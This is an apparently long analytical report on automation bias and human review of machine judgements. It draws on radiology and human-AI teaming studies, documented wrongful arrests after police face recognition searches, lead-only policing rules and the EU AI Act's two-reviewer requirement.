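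The clearest test of over-reliance among experts comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a grade that was supposedly from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen themselves. The first ten grades were all correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

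| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the suggestions had no influence and the images were equally hard, the two columns would be about the same. The gap is 60 percentage points for the inexperienced radiologists and 37 for the very experienced ones. It combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, and there is no way to separate them because the radiologists didn't first grade each image without a suggestion. Only five of the 27 radiologists were in the most experienced group, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain by differences in image difficulty.

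How far this applies to investigators depends on their task. Someone who grades the severity of thousands of posts, with a machine's grade already on the screen, is in much the same position as the radiologists. Each judgement is quick, the boundaries between categories are blurry, and nothing outside the item will reveal a mistake. Someone verifying one video of an airstrike can also check the uploader, the landscape, the weather that day and other people's footage. The journalists in Dungeons & Deepfakes used such outside evidence before they opened the detector. A wrong output is less likely to mislead an investigator who has already gathered other evidence.

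The wrong suggestions in the mammography study were also unusually frequent, at 12 in 40, and came after a run of correct ones. Real tools usually make fewer errors than that on familiar material, but they can make more on unfamiliar material.

### When a person and a machine together beat the better one alone

Over-reliance can cancel the benefit of having a person check the machine. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results spread around their average).

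The average combines very different results. People and AI together tended to do better than people alone when people were the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Losses were typical in tasks where people chose between given options, which include most flagging and labelling. Tasks where people created something, such as a text, looked more promising, but few were studied.

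In the invented example, the detector was right about 80 videos. The analyst overruled 8 of its right answers and 6 of its wrong ones, which lowered the score to 78. An analyst improves on the detector only if she overrules more wrong answers than right ones. This gets harder as the detector improves. If it is right about 95 videos in 100, an analyst who overrules 3 of its 5 errors still makes the result worse if she also overrules 4 right answers.

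For an investigator, a lot depends on whether the analyst or the machine is better at the task to begin with, and this can change with the material. The deepfake detectors that Postiglione and colleagues pooled were far less accurate on home videos than on benchmark ones. An analyst could be less accurate than the machine on one set of files and more accurate on the next, with nothing on the screen to indicate the change.

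Berger and colleagues re-analysed the same experiments in 2025 and found that people and machines together did relatively better when participants learned after each case whether they had been right. Most of the experiments gave no such feedback, so participants had little chance to learn when to trust the machine. Investigators often lack this feedback too, because many videos never receive a definitive verdict.

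Postiglione and colleagues (2026) found that combining people's judgements with those of detectors improved results on low- to medium-quality videos. This is consistent with the earlier average, because pooling separate judgements differs from showing a person the machine's answer and letting her decide. The disappointing results may therefore stem as much from having the machine advise a person as from limits on what people can add.

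### When people ignore good advice

Radiologists have also provided some of the best evidence for under-reliance. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions for chest X-rays and compared how they revised their opinions with how an ideal reasoner would have. Access to the predictions did not reliably improve the diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated it as separate evidence when it partly repeated what they had seen in the image, just as an analyst might wrongly treat the results of two related detectors as independent.

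This finding need not contradict the mammography study, because the two experiments were designed differently. Dratsch and colleagues planted errors and measured the harm they did, so they were very likely to find over-reliance. Agarwal and colleagues used a real system's predictions, which were often useful, so they had many chances to see people ignore good advice. The same radiologist could rely on the machine when an image is ambiguous and ignore it when she has already made up her mind.

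Fingerprint examiners also erred on the side of rejection. When the true match was first in the list, they failed to identify it about a quarter of the time. False matches occurred in at most 49 of the 3,680 lists, or 1.3%. Their caution is reasonable because a false match can send an innocent person to prison, while an inconclusive finding usually can't. A human rights group naming a suspected perpetrator has similar reasons to prefer a missed match to a false one. This reasoning doesn't apply to a team searching an archive for evidence, because a rejected video may never be reviewed again.

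Whether people "ignore correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice" also depends on whether we compare the number of mistakes or their rates. When the invented analyst and the detector disagreed, she rejected 40% of its correct answers and accepted 40% of its wrong ones. But the detector was right in twice as many of those disagreements as it was wrong, so she made eight errors through under-reliance and four through over-reliance. With a fairly accurate tool, under-reliance can easily cause more errors than over-reliance, even in a person who is no more prone to it. The reverse is true of a tool that is usually wrong.

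### Who took part, and on what cases

Few of these experiments involved anyone who does the work for a living. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed mainly used novices, who were lay people or crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks). The studies had an average of about 309 participants, but nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Large samples make the estimates more precise, but results from people with no stake in the answer may not be relevant to investigators.

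Seven of the 22 studies also simulated the AI, and *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (2025) asked 400 people to tell real images from synthetic ones with the help of a fictional detector. Simulation lets researchers set the accuracy of the advice, but invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. A real deepfake detector may fail on a dark, heavily compressed clip that a person would also struggle to judge, whereas an experimenter can put a wrong label on a clear image.

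Experiments need known answers too, so they tend to use cases that have already been settled. Researchers can't score a participant's judgement of a video whose authenticity is still disputed, yet investigators spend much of their effort on unsettled questions like this. Test sets also tend to contain a much higher proportion of what people are looking for than archives do. Even Dror and Wertheim, who took great care to imitate casework, put a true match in about half of their lists, although they note that real searches usually find none.

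Most of the studies also treat each decision as a separate event. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance develops over time, but an analyst may use the same detector every day for a year.

### What moves the balance

**Time pressure** pushes people towards the tool, though perhaps less directly than expected. The journalists turned to DeFake when they ran short of time for their usual checks, so they lacked the evidence that might have exposed a wrong result. Among the fingerprint examiners, quick comparisons were associated with more misses and a greater effect of rank. Hurry can therefore increase both kinds of mistake, and which one dominates will depend on whether it is quicker to accept the machine's answer or to move on to the next file.

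Checking also has to seem worth the effort. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people were less likely to over-rely on AI when a mistake would have consequences for them, such as sending an unprofessional email to their boss, than when they were judging the sentiment of a tweet. The journalists' extra care with high-impact stories fits this. The worry for an investigation is that analysts may leave thousands of small labels unchecked because each seems trivial, and somebody later adds them up into a chart.

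Expertise in the subject seems to reduce overreliance but not eliminate it. The very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the images wrong when the automated suggestion was wrong. Raees and Papangelis report that people without expertise rely more on AI as a task becomes harder, which is when the AI is also likely to make mistakes. Experts can also rely too little on AI if they give their own first opinion more weight than it deserves.

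**Prior belief** leads analysts to accept results that fit their suspicions too easily, as some of the journalists did, and may lead them to dismiss contradictory results without considering them. In an investigation, those suspicions often come from the case itself. A team that has documented ten attacks by one militia will find it easy to believe a match that points to an eleventh.

**Seeing a tool's errors** can change people's reliance on it quickly, and sometimes too much. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts before they chose between its forecasts and a person's. Those who had watched it were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They seemed to forgive human mistakes more readily. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography study may have increased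 reliance instead. An analyst's first week with a detector could therefore influence her reliance more than its measured accuracy does, even though a week's results depend largely on chance.

Rare errors are hard to catch because people stop expecting them. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. No machine advised them, so the comparison is loose, but the errors an analyst looks for when checking a good detector are also rare.

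Better tools can still leave fewer errors behind, even when analysts check the outputs less carefully. Suppose a team checks 1,000 outputs from a detector that is wrong 30% of the time, and accepts 40% of the errors, or 120. With a detector that is wrong 1% of the time, inattentive analysts might accept 90% of the errors, but that is only nine. If the material then changes, for instance because a new video generator appears, the error rate may climb back to 30% while the analysts still expect 1%. If they go on accepting 90% of the errors, they will miss 270.

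## Did required human review prevent wrongful arrests after face recognition searches?

Participants in most of these experiments faced only minor consequences for a wrong answer, but police use of face recognition has put innocent people in jail, even where the rules required a human check. Many American departments tell officers that a match is only an "investigative lead", to be confirmed with other evidence before an arrest. Reporters and lawyers have documented more than a dozen cases in which the lead was wrong and nobody caught the error in time to prevent an arrest. These cases show in detail how review fails, but not how often it works, because leads that detectives reject rarely make the news.

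### From a camera image to a warrant

A search starts with a *probe image*, a picture of an unknown person, such as a frame from a shop's security camera. Somebody may crop, brighten or otherwise edit it. A neural network converts the face into a *template*, a list of numbers representing its features. The software then scores how similar this template is to that of each face in a *gallery*, which may contain mugshots, driving licence photos or pictures copied from social media. It returns either the faces that score above a threshold or a ranked list of the closest ones.

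In some departments, a trained examiner reviews the candidates and passes on one or none. A detective then investigates the candidate, may show a witness a line-up (usually a set of photographs), and asks a judge for an arrest warrant.

| Step | How an error can enter | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe image | The face is blurred, shadowed or turned away | A minimum standard of image quality |
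| Editing | The changes alter the face | A search with the original picture |
| Template and comparison | Two people's faces produce similar numbers | A stricter threshold, which also misses more true matches |
| Gallery | The culprit isn't in it | A search that can return nobody |
| Ranked candidates | The user takes the top name for the answer | A warning that every name may be wrong |
| Examiner | A lookalike is convincing | Specialist training and a separate second opinion |
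| Detective | The search for evidence stops at the match | A check on where the candidate was at the time |
| Line-up | The witness picks the lookalike | Other evidence before any line-up |
| Warrant | The judge doesn't learn how police got the name | Full disclosure in the application |

The photo police use for a face recognition search doesn't always show the suspect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a detective whose surveillance image was too poor to produce a result. He thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so he searched with a photo of Harrelson instead.

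Users can also mistake a similarity score for the probability that two pictures show the same person. Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger in 2023 after a casino's system matched him with a man the casino had banned. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports a sworn statement by a former guard there, who recalled up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100%. He estimated that up to half of all alerts were false, while the casino's security director estimated about 10%.

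A larger gallery gives the software more chances to find a stranger who resembles the person in the photo. Suppose the software wrongly matches photos of two different people once in a million comparisons, and that the comparisons are independent. The chance that a search of a million strangers returns at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The average is one false match per search, and it rises to 30 with 30 million strangers. If the culprit is in that larger gallery half the time, and the software always finds him when he is, fewer than 2% of the names it returns will be right.

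Real comparisons aren't independent, since relatives and people of the same age and sex look more alike than random pairs do. But the basic problem remains, and it is worst when the culprit isn't in the gallery, because every name on the list is then wrong. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) describes a complaint in which lawyers for Robert Dillon, a Florida man, make this point.

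### Three arrests

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo from one of the fake cards through Clearview AI, a service whose gallery holds billions of pictures from the internet. According to *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* (Sottile, 2026), the search returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo police didn't think they had enough evidence to charge anyone themselves, but they sent the result to Fargo police.

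A judge signed a warrant for Lipps on 1 July. Officers arrested her on 14 July and held her in Tennessee for more than three months before taking her to Fargo, North Dakota. She said she had never been to the state before. Her lawyer there obtained bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes, and the charges were dropped on 23 December. She left jail on Christmas Eve after more than five months, and by then she had lost her home and car.

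Fargo detectives could have checked Lipps's whereabouts before they asked for a warrant. They also skipped a search with the banks' surveillance photos, because they wrongly assumed that West Fargo had already submitted them. That search mattered because the photo used for the match came from a forged card. Even a correct match would have identified only the person in that photo, who wasn't necessarily the woman at the counter. Lipps alleges that she has a neck tattoo and the woman in the footage doesn't, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*.

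Parts of the story are still in dispute. Fargo police told CNN that they had taken other investigative steps, though it is unclear what evidence these produced. Part of Lipps's detention in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. Prosecutors could still refile the charges. Lipps sued the city and a detective in September 2026, and her lawyer said that nobody had formally acknowledged her innocence (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

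In Dillon's case, the investigating officer made a useful check, but it didn't stop the arrest. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. According to Dillon's lawsuit, an officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a screen, and the face in the photos was partly shadowed and turned to one side. A search with these photos returned Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away and whom a police report described as a 93% match. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that the investigating officer then searched a licence plate database, which had no record of Dillon's vehicles in Jacksonville Beach within 48 hours of the incident.

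A restaurant employee picked Dillon's photo from a line-up, and police got a warrant. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group that represents Dillon, says in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) that police didn't tell the court about the licence plate search, or that an employee had called the culprit a regular customer. Dillon's lawyers also believe that police never asked McDonald's for the records of an online order the culprit was collecting. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the case more than two months later, after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work on the day of the crime.

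Some of the police who wanted Kimberlee Williams arrested may not have known that her name came from software, because it reached them through other people. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, describe how a bank investigator sent a picture of a fraud suspect to Crimedex, a mailing list for police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face recognition search and sent back Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that face recognition had produced the name, but told police in two other counties only that the woman had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case.

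A single match had come to look like two separate pieces of evidence, a person's recognition of Williams and a police investigation. Detectives compared the photos, thought the women looked alike, and obtained warrants without checking whether Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, could have been in Maryland. Her social media posts, tagged with locations in Oklahoma, would have given them reason to doubt that she had been there. Guards at a military base found the warrants during an identity check in June 2021, and she spent six months in jail.

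### Why a line-up pick adds so little

Dillon's arrest rested on a software match and a witness identification, which may not have been independent evidence. The software chose him because he resembled the man in the footage, and the witness may have picked him for the same reason. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies mistaken identifications, explains in Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* that a search is likely to find people who look very like the suspect, so a witness is likely to identify one of them even if that person is innocent.

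The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a witness's pick from a line-up supports guilt. Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time, because the innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the others in the line-up do. The ratio is 6, so a pick raises a 50% probability of guilt to 86%. If software found the innocent suspect by searching millions of people for a lookalike, witnesses might pick him 50% of the time. The ratio would then be 1.2, and a pick would raise the probability from 50% to only 55%.

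Independent evidence, such as a fingerprint, a payment record or a phone's location, is no more likely to point to a lookalike than to anyone else. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests in which a face recognition result tainted a line-up.

Some line-ups were worse. Detroit police investigating Robert Williams for theft had no eyewitness, so they showed the surveillance video to an employee of the store's insurance company, who then picked Williams from a set of photos. She could only repeat the software's comparison of the same poor image with his picture. In St. Louis, police steered an assault victim towards identifying Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail.

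### How many wrongful arrests have there been?

For its January 2025 investigation *Arrested by AI*, *The Washington Post* tried to find out how often officers corroborate face recognition matches. Its reporters identified 75 departments that use the technology, and 40 shared records of cases in which it led to arrests. Records from 17 of those departments lacked enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. Of the other 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

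Fifteen of the 23 departments, about 65%, had made at least one arrest that lacked evidence. That isn't the share of arrests that lacked evidence, and departments that share their records may differ from those that don't. The *Post* also examined eight known wrongful arrests. *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that police had failed to check alibis in six of them, failed to collect key evidence in five, ignored suspects' physical characteristics in three, and ignored contradictory evidence in two.

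Later totals differ widely. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Facial recognition is jailing the wrong people* calls Lipps at least the ninth victim. Yu and Wessler's April 2026 list has 14 names. The ACLU reported 15 in June, and by late September Clare Garvie of the Policing Project at New York University knew of at least 16.

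The figure of nine looks like the *Post*'s eight plus Lipps. It is too low even on the Federation's evidence, since its report also describes Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025, after the *Post*'s count. Cases that surfaced late account for more of the undercount. Police had already arrested 11 of the people on the ACLU's list when the *Post* counted eight. The list didn't include Kimberlee Williams's arrest until almost five years after it happened, and it doesn't include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in January 2025.

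Some cases are hard to classify. A woman in Detroit alleges that face recognition led to her arrest, but police told Michigan Public (2025) that they hadn't used it and had become interested in her because of a licence plate. "At least 16" is therefore a reasonable count of publicly known cases as of September 2026, but it depends on what lawyers and journalists have been able to establish.

Nobody knows how many wrongful arrests have followed face recognition searches, or what share of searches leads to one. Most police departments don't have to report their searches, and few keep records of them. New York police made 2,878 arrests resulting from face recognition in the first five years of its use, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but we can't tell from that figure how many of those people were guilty. If 1% of those arrests were mistaken, that would be about 29 wrongful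 arrests, more than all the known ones in the country.

The known victims also tended to have unusually good proof of innocence, such as bank records from another state. Someone who lived near the crime and spent the evening alone would find the same error much harder to expose. Defendants often don't learn that police used face recognition, because prosecutors don't always have to tell them. But the software has also produced many correct leads that never became news, and nobody has a good count of those either.

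### Is the software at fault, or the police?

Biometric Update, a trade publication, argues that the software usually isn't the problem. Summarizing the *Post*'s findings, it blames police for skipping the investigation and says the software is, if anything, "too good at its job" of finding similar faces. *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* again calls biased policing and bad protocol the root problems. The three arrests above give this argument considerable support, because a phone call to an employer or a request for bank records could have cleared each person.

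Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also support part of the argument. In 2025, when the best system searched 1.6 million mugshots for a match to another mugshot, it gave a false match in about one search in 300 and missed a true match in about one in 2,000. If the comparisons were independent, that would mean one false match in about 530 million comparisons, far better than the one in a million assumed earlier. But even at that rate, a search of the 70 billion images Clearview claims to have would return about 130 false matches. This estimate is rough at best, because Clearview can set a stricter threshold and must have many pictures of the same people.

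Accuracy falls as the pictures get worse. In NIST's results as of 30 March 2026, the best system at comparing two mugshots missed a true match about one time in 500 when set to allow one false match in a million. The same system missed about one in 30 when it compared kiosk camera photos with a gallery of visa photos. A kiosk photo is still much better than a phone picture of a security screen. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project says nobody has independently tested the software as police typically use it, with poor surveillance images and an officer choosing from a list. NIST's results therefore can't establish that the software was accurate in cases like Dillon's.

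Among the ten best systems in NIST's March 2025 tests, the false positive rate was on average about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. For the top system, the rate ranged from about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

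The most extreme ratios come from small groups and are uncertain. Mislabelled photos and differences between countries' cameras may also inflate them. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation's researchers that in practice his company finds a difference of about 1.5 times between racial groups. Biometric Update says that the top-ranked algorithms have very small differences between groups. The absolute gap in error rates can be that small while the ratio remains large, and the ratio matters more when a search covers millions of faces. If one group has a false match rate of one in a million and another has 23 in a million, searching a million people from each group returns on average one stranger from the first and 23 from the second.

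Most of the people in the known cases are Black, although Lipps and Dillon are white. The algorithms may not be the only reason. Lazzaro cites a 2020 ACLU study that found police arrest Black people more often for minor crimes, so their faces are more likely to be in mugshot galleries.

Unfamiliar faces are hard to compare, and the software's errors tend to involve faces that people also find difficult. This makes the assumption that people can easily catch those errors the weakest part of the trade press's reply. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White et al., 2015) tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. Participants made errors more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while specialist face examiners did better by 20 percentage points, so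 practice alone doesn't seem to be enough.

Trained examiners can improve on an algorithm's accuracy under the right conditions. Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, tested 57 forensic face examiners, several other groups and four algorithms on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. They measured accuracy as the chance that a pair showing the same person gets a higher rating than a pair showing two people. The median was 93% for examiners and 68% for students, while the best algorithm reached 96%. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores raised the median to 100%, a better result than averaging the ratings of two examiners.

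Examiners and algorithms together can still make mistakes, despite a perfect median on 20 pairs. The examiners also had months to complete the test and rated each pair without seeing the algorithm's score, whereas a detective usually sees a face only because the software has already suggested it. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of faces. Their ratings shifted when the faces were labelled with an earlier decision on whether they matched, regardless of whether the volunteers thought a person or a computer had made that decision. So a detective who agrees with the software's suggestion isn't giving the independent second opinion that Phillips and colleagues tested.

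### "Investigative lead only"

When detective Ryan Kilmer of the Florence, Kentucky, police department investigated an attempt to cash a fraudulent cheque in August 2024, the department's policy allowed face recognition to be used only for leads. A match couldn't establish probable cause (the reasonable grounds an arrest requires) without further investigation. Kilmer searched with a clear image from the bank's camera and got a mugshot of Osorio. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an Argentine account of the court's ruling, Kilmer wrote in his criminal complaint that he had found the mugshot with "investigative tools" and that it matched the video. Osorio spent about two weeks in jail, though he had been at work in Nebraska when the suspect was in the bank.

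New York's police have a more detailed policy. A specialist unit checks the quality of the probe and reviews the matches, and detectives may treat a candidate only as a lead. They still arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect the victim had described. Police in Detroit arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the surveillance footage wasn't visibly pregnant. In most of these cases, officers did add something to the match:

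| Person arrested | What police added to the match | What pointed the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Angela Lipps | Other steps, which police haven't specified | Bank records from Tennessee |
| Robert Dillon | A restaurant employee's line-up pick | No trace of his vehicles; at work that day |
| Kimberlee Williams | Detectives' own comparison of photos | Life and family in Oklahoma |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | A detective's own comparison of photos | At work in Nebraska |
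| Trevis Williams | The victim's line-up pick | Height and weight |
| Porcha Woodruff | The victim's line-up pick | Advanced pregnancy |
| Robert Williams | A line-up pick by someone who had seen only the video | An alibi that police didn't investigate |

In at least six of these seven cases, police confirmed a judgement about a face with another judgement about the same face. A lead-only rule that requires "corroboration" without defining it allows this. People could have done well at the more routine work of finding out where the candidate had been. The cases suggest that the rule should require evidence that doesn't depend on the candidate's appearance, and require it before anyone shows the candidate's photo to a witness.

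Courts have not ruled consistently on arrests that follow face recognition searches. In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith let Osorio's lawsuit against Kilmer proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he also saw good reason to believe Kilmer wouldn't have got the warrant if he had explained how he identified Osorio. But another federal judge dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against the officer who had prepared her warrant. White, in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*, reports that Woodruff's lawyer hadn't shown that the officer lacked probable cause, given that the victim had picked her from a line-up. A line-up pick can therefore greatly affect how a court rules, even when it adds little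 information.

Under a settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit police may no longer seek a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a line-up. Indiana has a similar law. These rules wouldn't necessarily stop a detective who relies on his own comparison of two photos, as in Osorio's case. In *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest*, the ACLU asks Maryland police for a broader ban on arrests based only on a match followed by any human identification.

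Fargo police took a different approach, issuing a temporary directive with five requirements, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). Only the criminal investigation division may use the technology, a unit commander must approve and track each use, and a state or federal body must run the search instead of another police department. A commander might well ask for more evidence, but none of the five requirements makes a detective establish where a suspect was at the time of the crime. If the state's examiners returned a convincing lookalike, the same mistake could happen again.

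The lead-only rule seems to have worked once in the Lipps case, when West Fargo police had the same match and didn't charge her. There may be thousands of similar decisions elsewhere, so the known failures don't show that such rules are useless. But the rules leave a lot to the individual detective, and nobody has measured how often detectives comply.

### Two reviewers under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires that they be able to remain aware of it. This last requirement is modest, and the radiologists in the mammography experiment would probably have met it.

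The article is stricter about *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people from a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database. The user may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate.

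A much larger exception lets EU or national lawmakers waive the second reviewer in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. For searches of recorded images, Article 26 separately bars police from making a decision that legally harms someone based only on the system's output. This resembles an American lead-only rule, and it has the same weakness if a second look at the face is enough to satisfy it.

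Even two reviewers may not be enough to prevent a wrongful arrest. Detectives handling Kimberlee Williams's case in Maryland compared the photos and thought she looked like the suspect. Trained examiners working separately would have had a better chance of noticing differences between the faces, but the article doesn't require them to check where she was or to judge the faces without knowing the software's score.

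These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems such as remote biometric identification. It entered into force in July 2026, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. So the two-person requirement has not yet been tested in practice.

### Can a review rule make things worse?

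In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial tools. An agency can adopt software that nobody would trust on its own by promising that a person will check it. If the check fails, that person takes the blame, while the officials who bought the tool and the company that sold it avoid responsibility.

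The Fargo case partly fits this account. Clearview says its results need independent corroboration, West Fargo had a lead-only policy, and the state's attorney's office reviewed the case before a judge signed the warrant. Each safeguard gave people at the next step a reason to think that someone else had done the checking. Vagle argues in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that police can also use the software itself as an "accountability sink" by blaming a machine whose workings nobody can inspect. Fargo's police chief did describe reliance on information from West Fargo's system as part of the problem, although he also admitted his own department's errors.

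Police obtained additional confirmation before arresting Dillon and Trevis Williams, and in both cases it was wrong. These arrests count against the view of a commentator quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, who thinks a simple requirement for additional confirmation would probably remove most of the risk of discrimination. A more precise rule could do better. Detroit's ban on warrants based on a match and a line-up specifies which evidence isn't enough, so a judge can see whether officers have complied.

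Weak review may still be better than none. Without a lead-only policy, West Fargo might have charged Lipps too, and Osorio's lawyers couldn't have pointed out that Kilmer had broken his department's rule. Kilmer's case also suggests that courts can hold a detective responsible for relying on software, which partly answers Vagle. It does less to answer Green, because Green worries that the person at the end of the process will take the blame for a tool that others chose.

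Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that the tool suits the task and that people can in fact oversee it, and he wants the public to be able to review that justification. He doesn't conclude that people should stop checking algorithms. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have gone further than his proposal and banned police use of face recognition, which prevents these errors but also gives up the correct leads. To meet Green's standard, a police department would have to search with surveillance images of people whose identities it already knew, include some people who weren't in the gallery, and count how many of the false candidates its own detectives rejected.

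## Which way of combining human and machine judgement makes the fewest errors?

Most of the detectives behind the wrongful arrests saw the software's candidate first and then judged the face themselves. This advisor arrangement is the usual way of putting a person in charge of a machine's output. The alternatives are triage, independent judgement with a tie-break, and deferral. Independent judgement with a tie-break has the best evidence so far, but its advantage depends on the machine usually being right.

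### The same posts under four arrangements

Suppose a team uses an analyst and a program to decide whether each of 1,000 posts incites violence. In triage, the program ranks the posts and the analyst judges them in that order until she reaches a cut-off. With advice, she judges every post and sees the program's answer before she settles on her own. With a tie-break, she judges every post without seeing the program's answer, and a second analyst judges only the posts on which she and the program disagree. With deferral, she judges only the posts on which the program isn't confident.

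| Arrangement | Human judgements needed | Error it lets through most easily | Who answers for the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | As many as the team chooses to make | A relevant post below the cut-off | The analyst for what she read, whoever set the cut-off for the rest |
| Advisor | 1,000 | A wrong answer she accepts or a right one she rejects | The analyst |
| Tie-break | 1,000, plus one for each disagreement | A mistake the analyst and the program both make | The first analyst if she agreed with the program, otherwise the second |
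| Deferral | One for each post the program passes on | A confident mistake by the program | The analyst for the posts she decided, whoever approved the threshold for the rest |

*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a case study of content moderation, was an early attempt to avoid the labour that machine advice requires. It points out that advice doesn't scale to large volumes because a person still has to make every decision. Deferral saves that labour because nobody looks at most of the posts. This may be acceptable for a chart of trends, but a finding that a named person incited violence needs somebody who has read the post and can defend the decision.

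### Tie-break against advice in ten datasets

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tie-break, which it calls the hybrid confirmation tree, with the advisor arrangement. It used ten datasets from earlier experiments, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. In those experiments, doctors diagnosed skin and bowel lesions, and other participants judged deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and how likely an offender was to be rearrested.

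The researchers simulated the tie-breaker using judgements that people had made without AI. They formed every possible pair of people who had judged the same case, worked out what each pair and the AI would have decided together, and compared these results with the decisions people had made after seeing the AI's advice. A real tie-breaker who knows that two colleagues have disagreed, or that one of them is a machine, might decide differently.

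The tie-break was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval of 3.73 to 5.27. On 54 videos, half of them deepfakes, the advantage was 4.6 points with an AI that was right 78% of the time. The result for political headlines was much less certain, with an interval from 4 points worse than advice to 10 points better. The AI in that case was ChatGPT 3.5, which was right on 52% of headlines if its "unsure" answers count as wrong.

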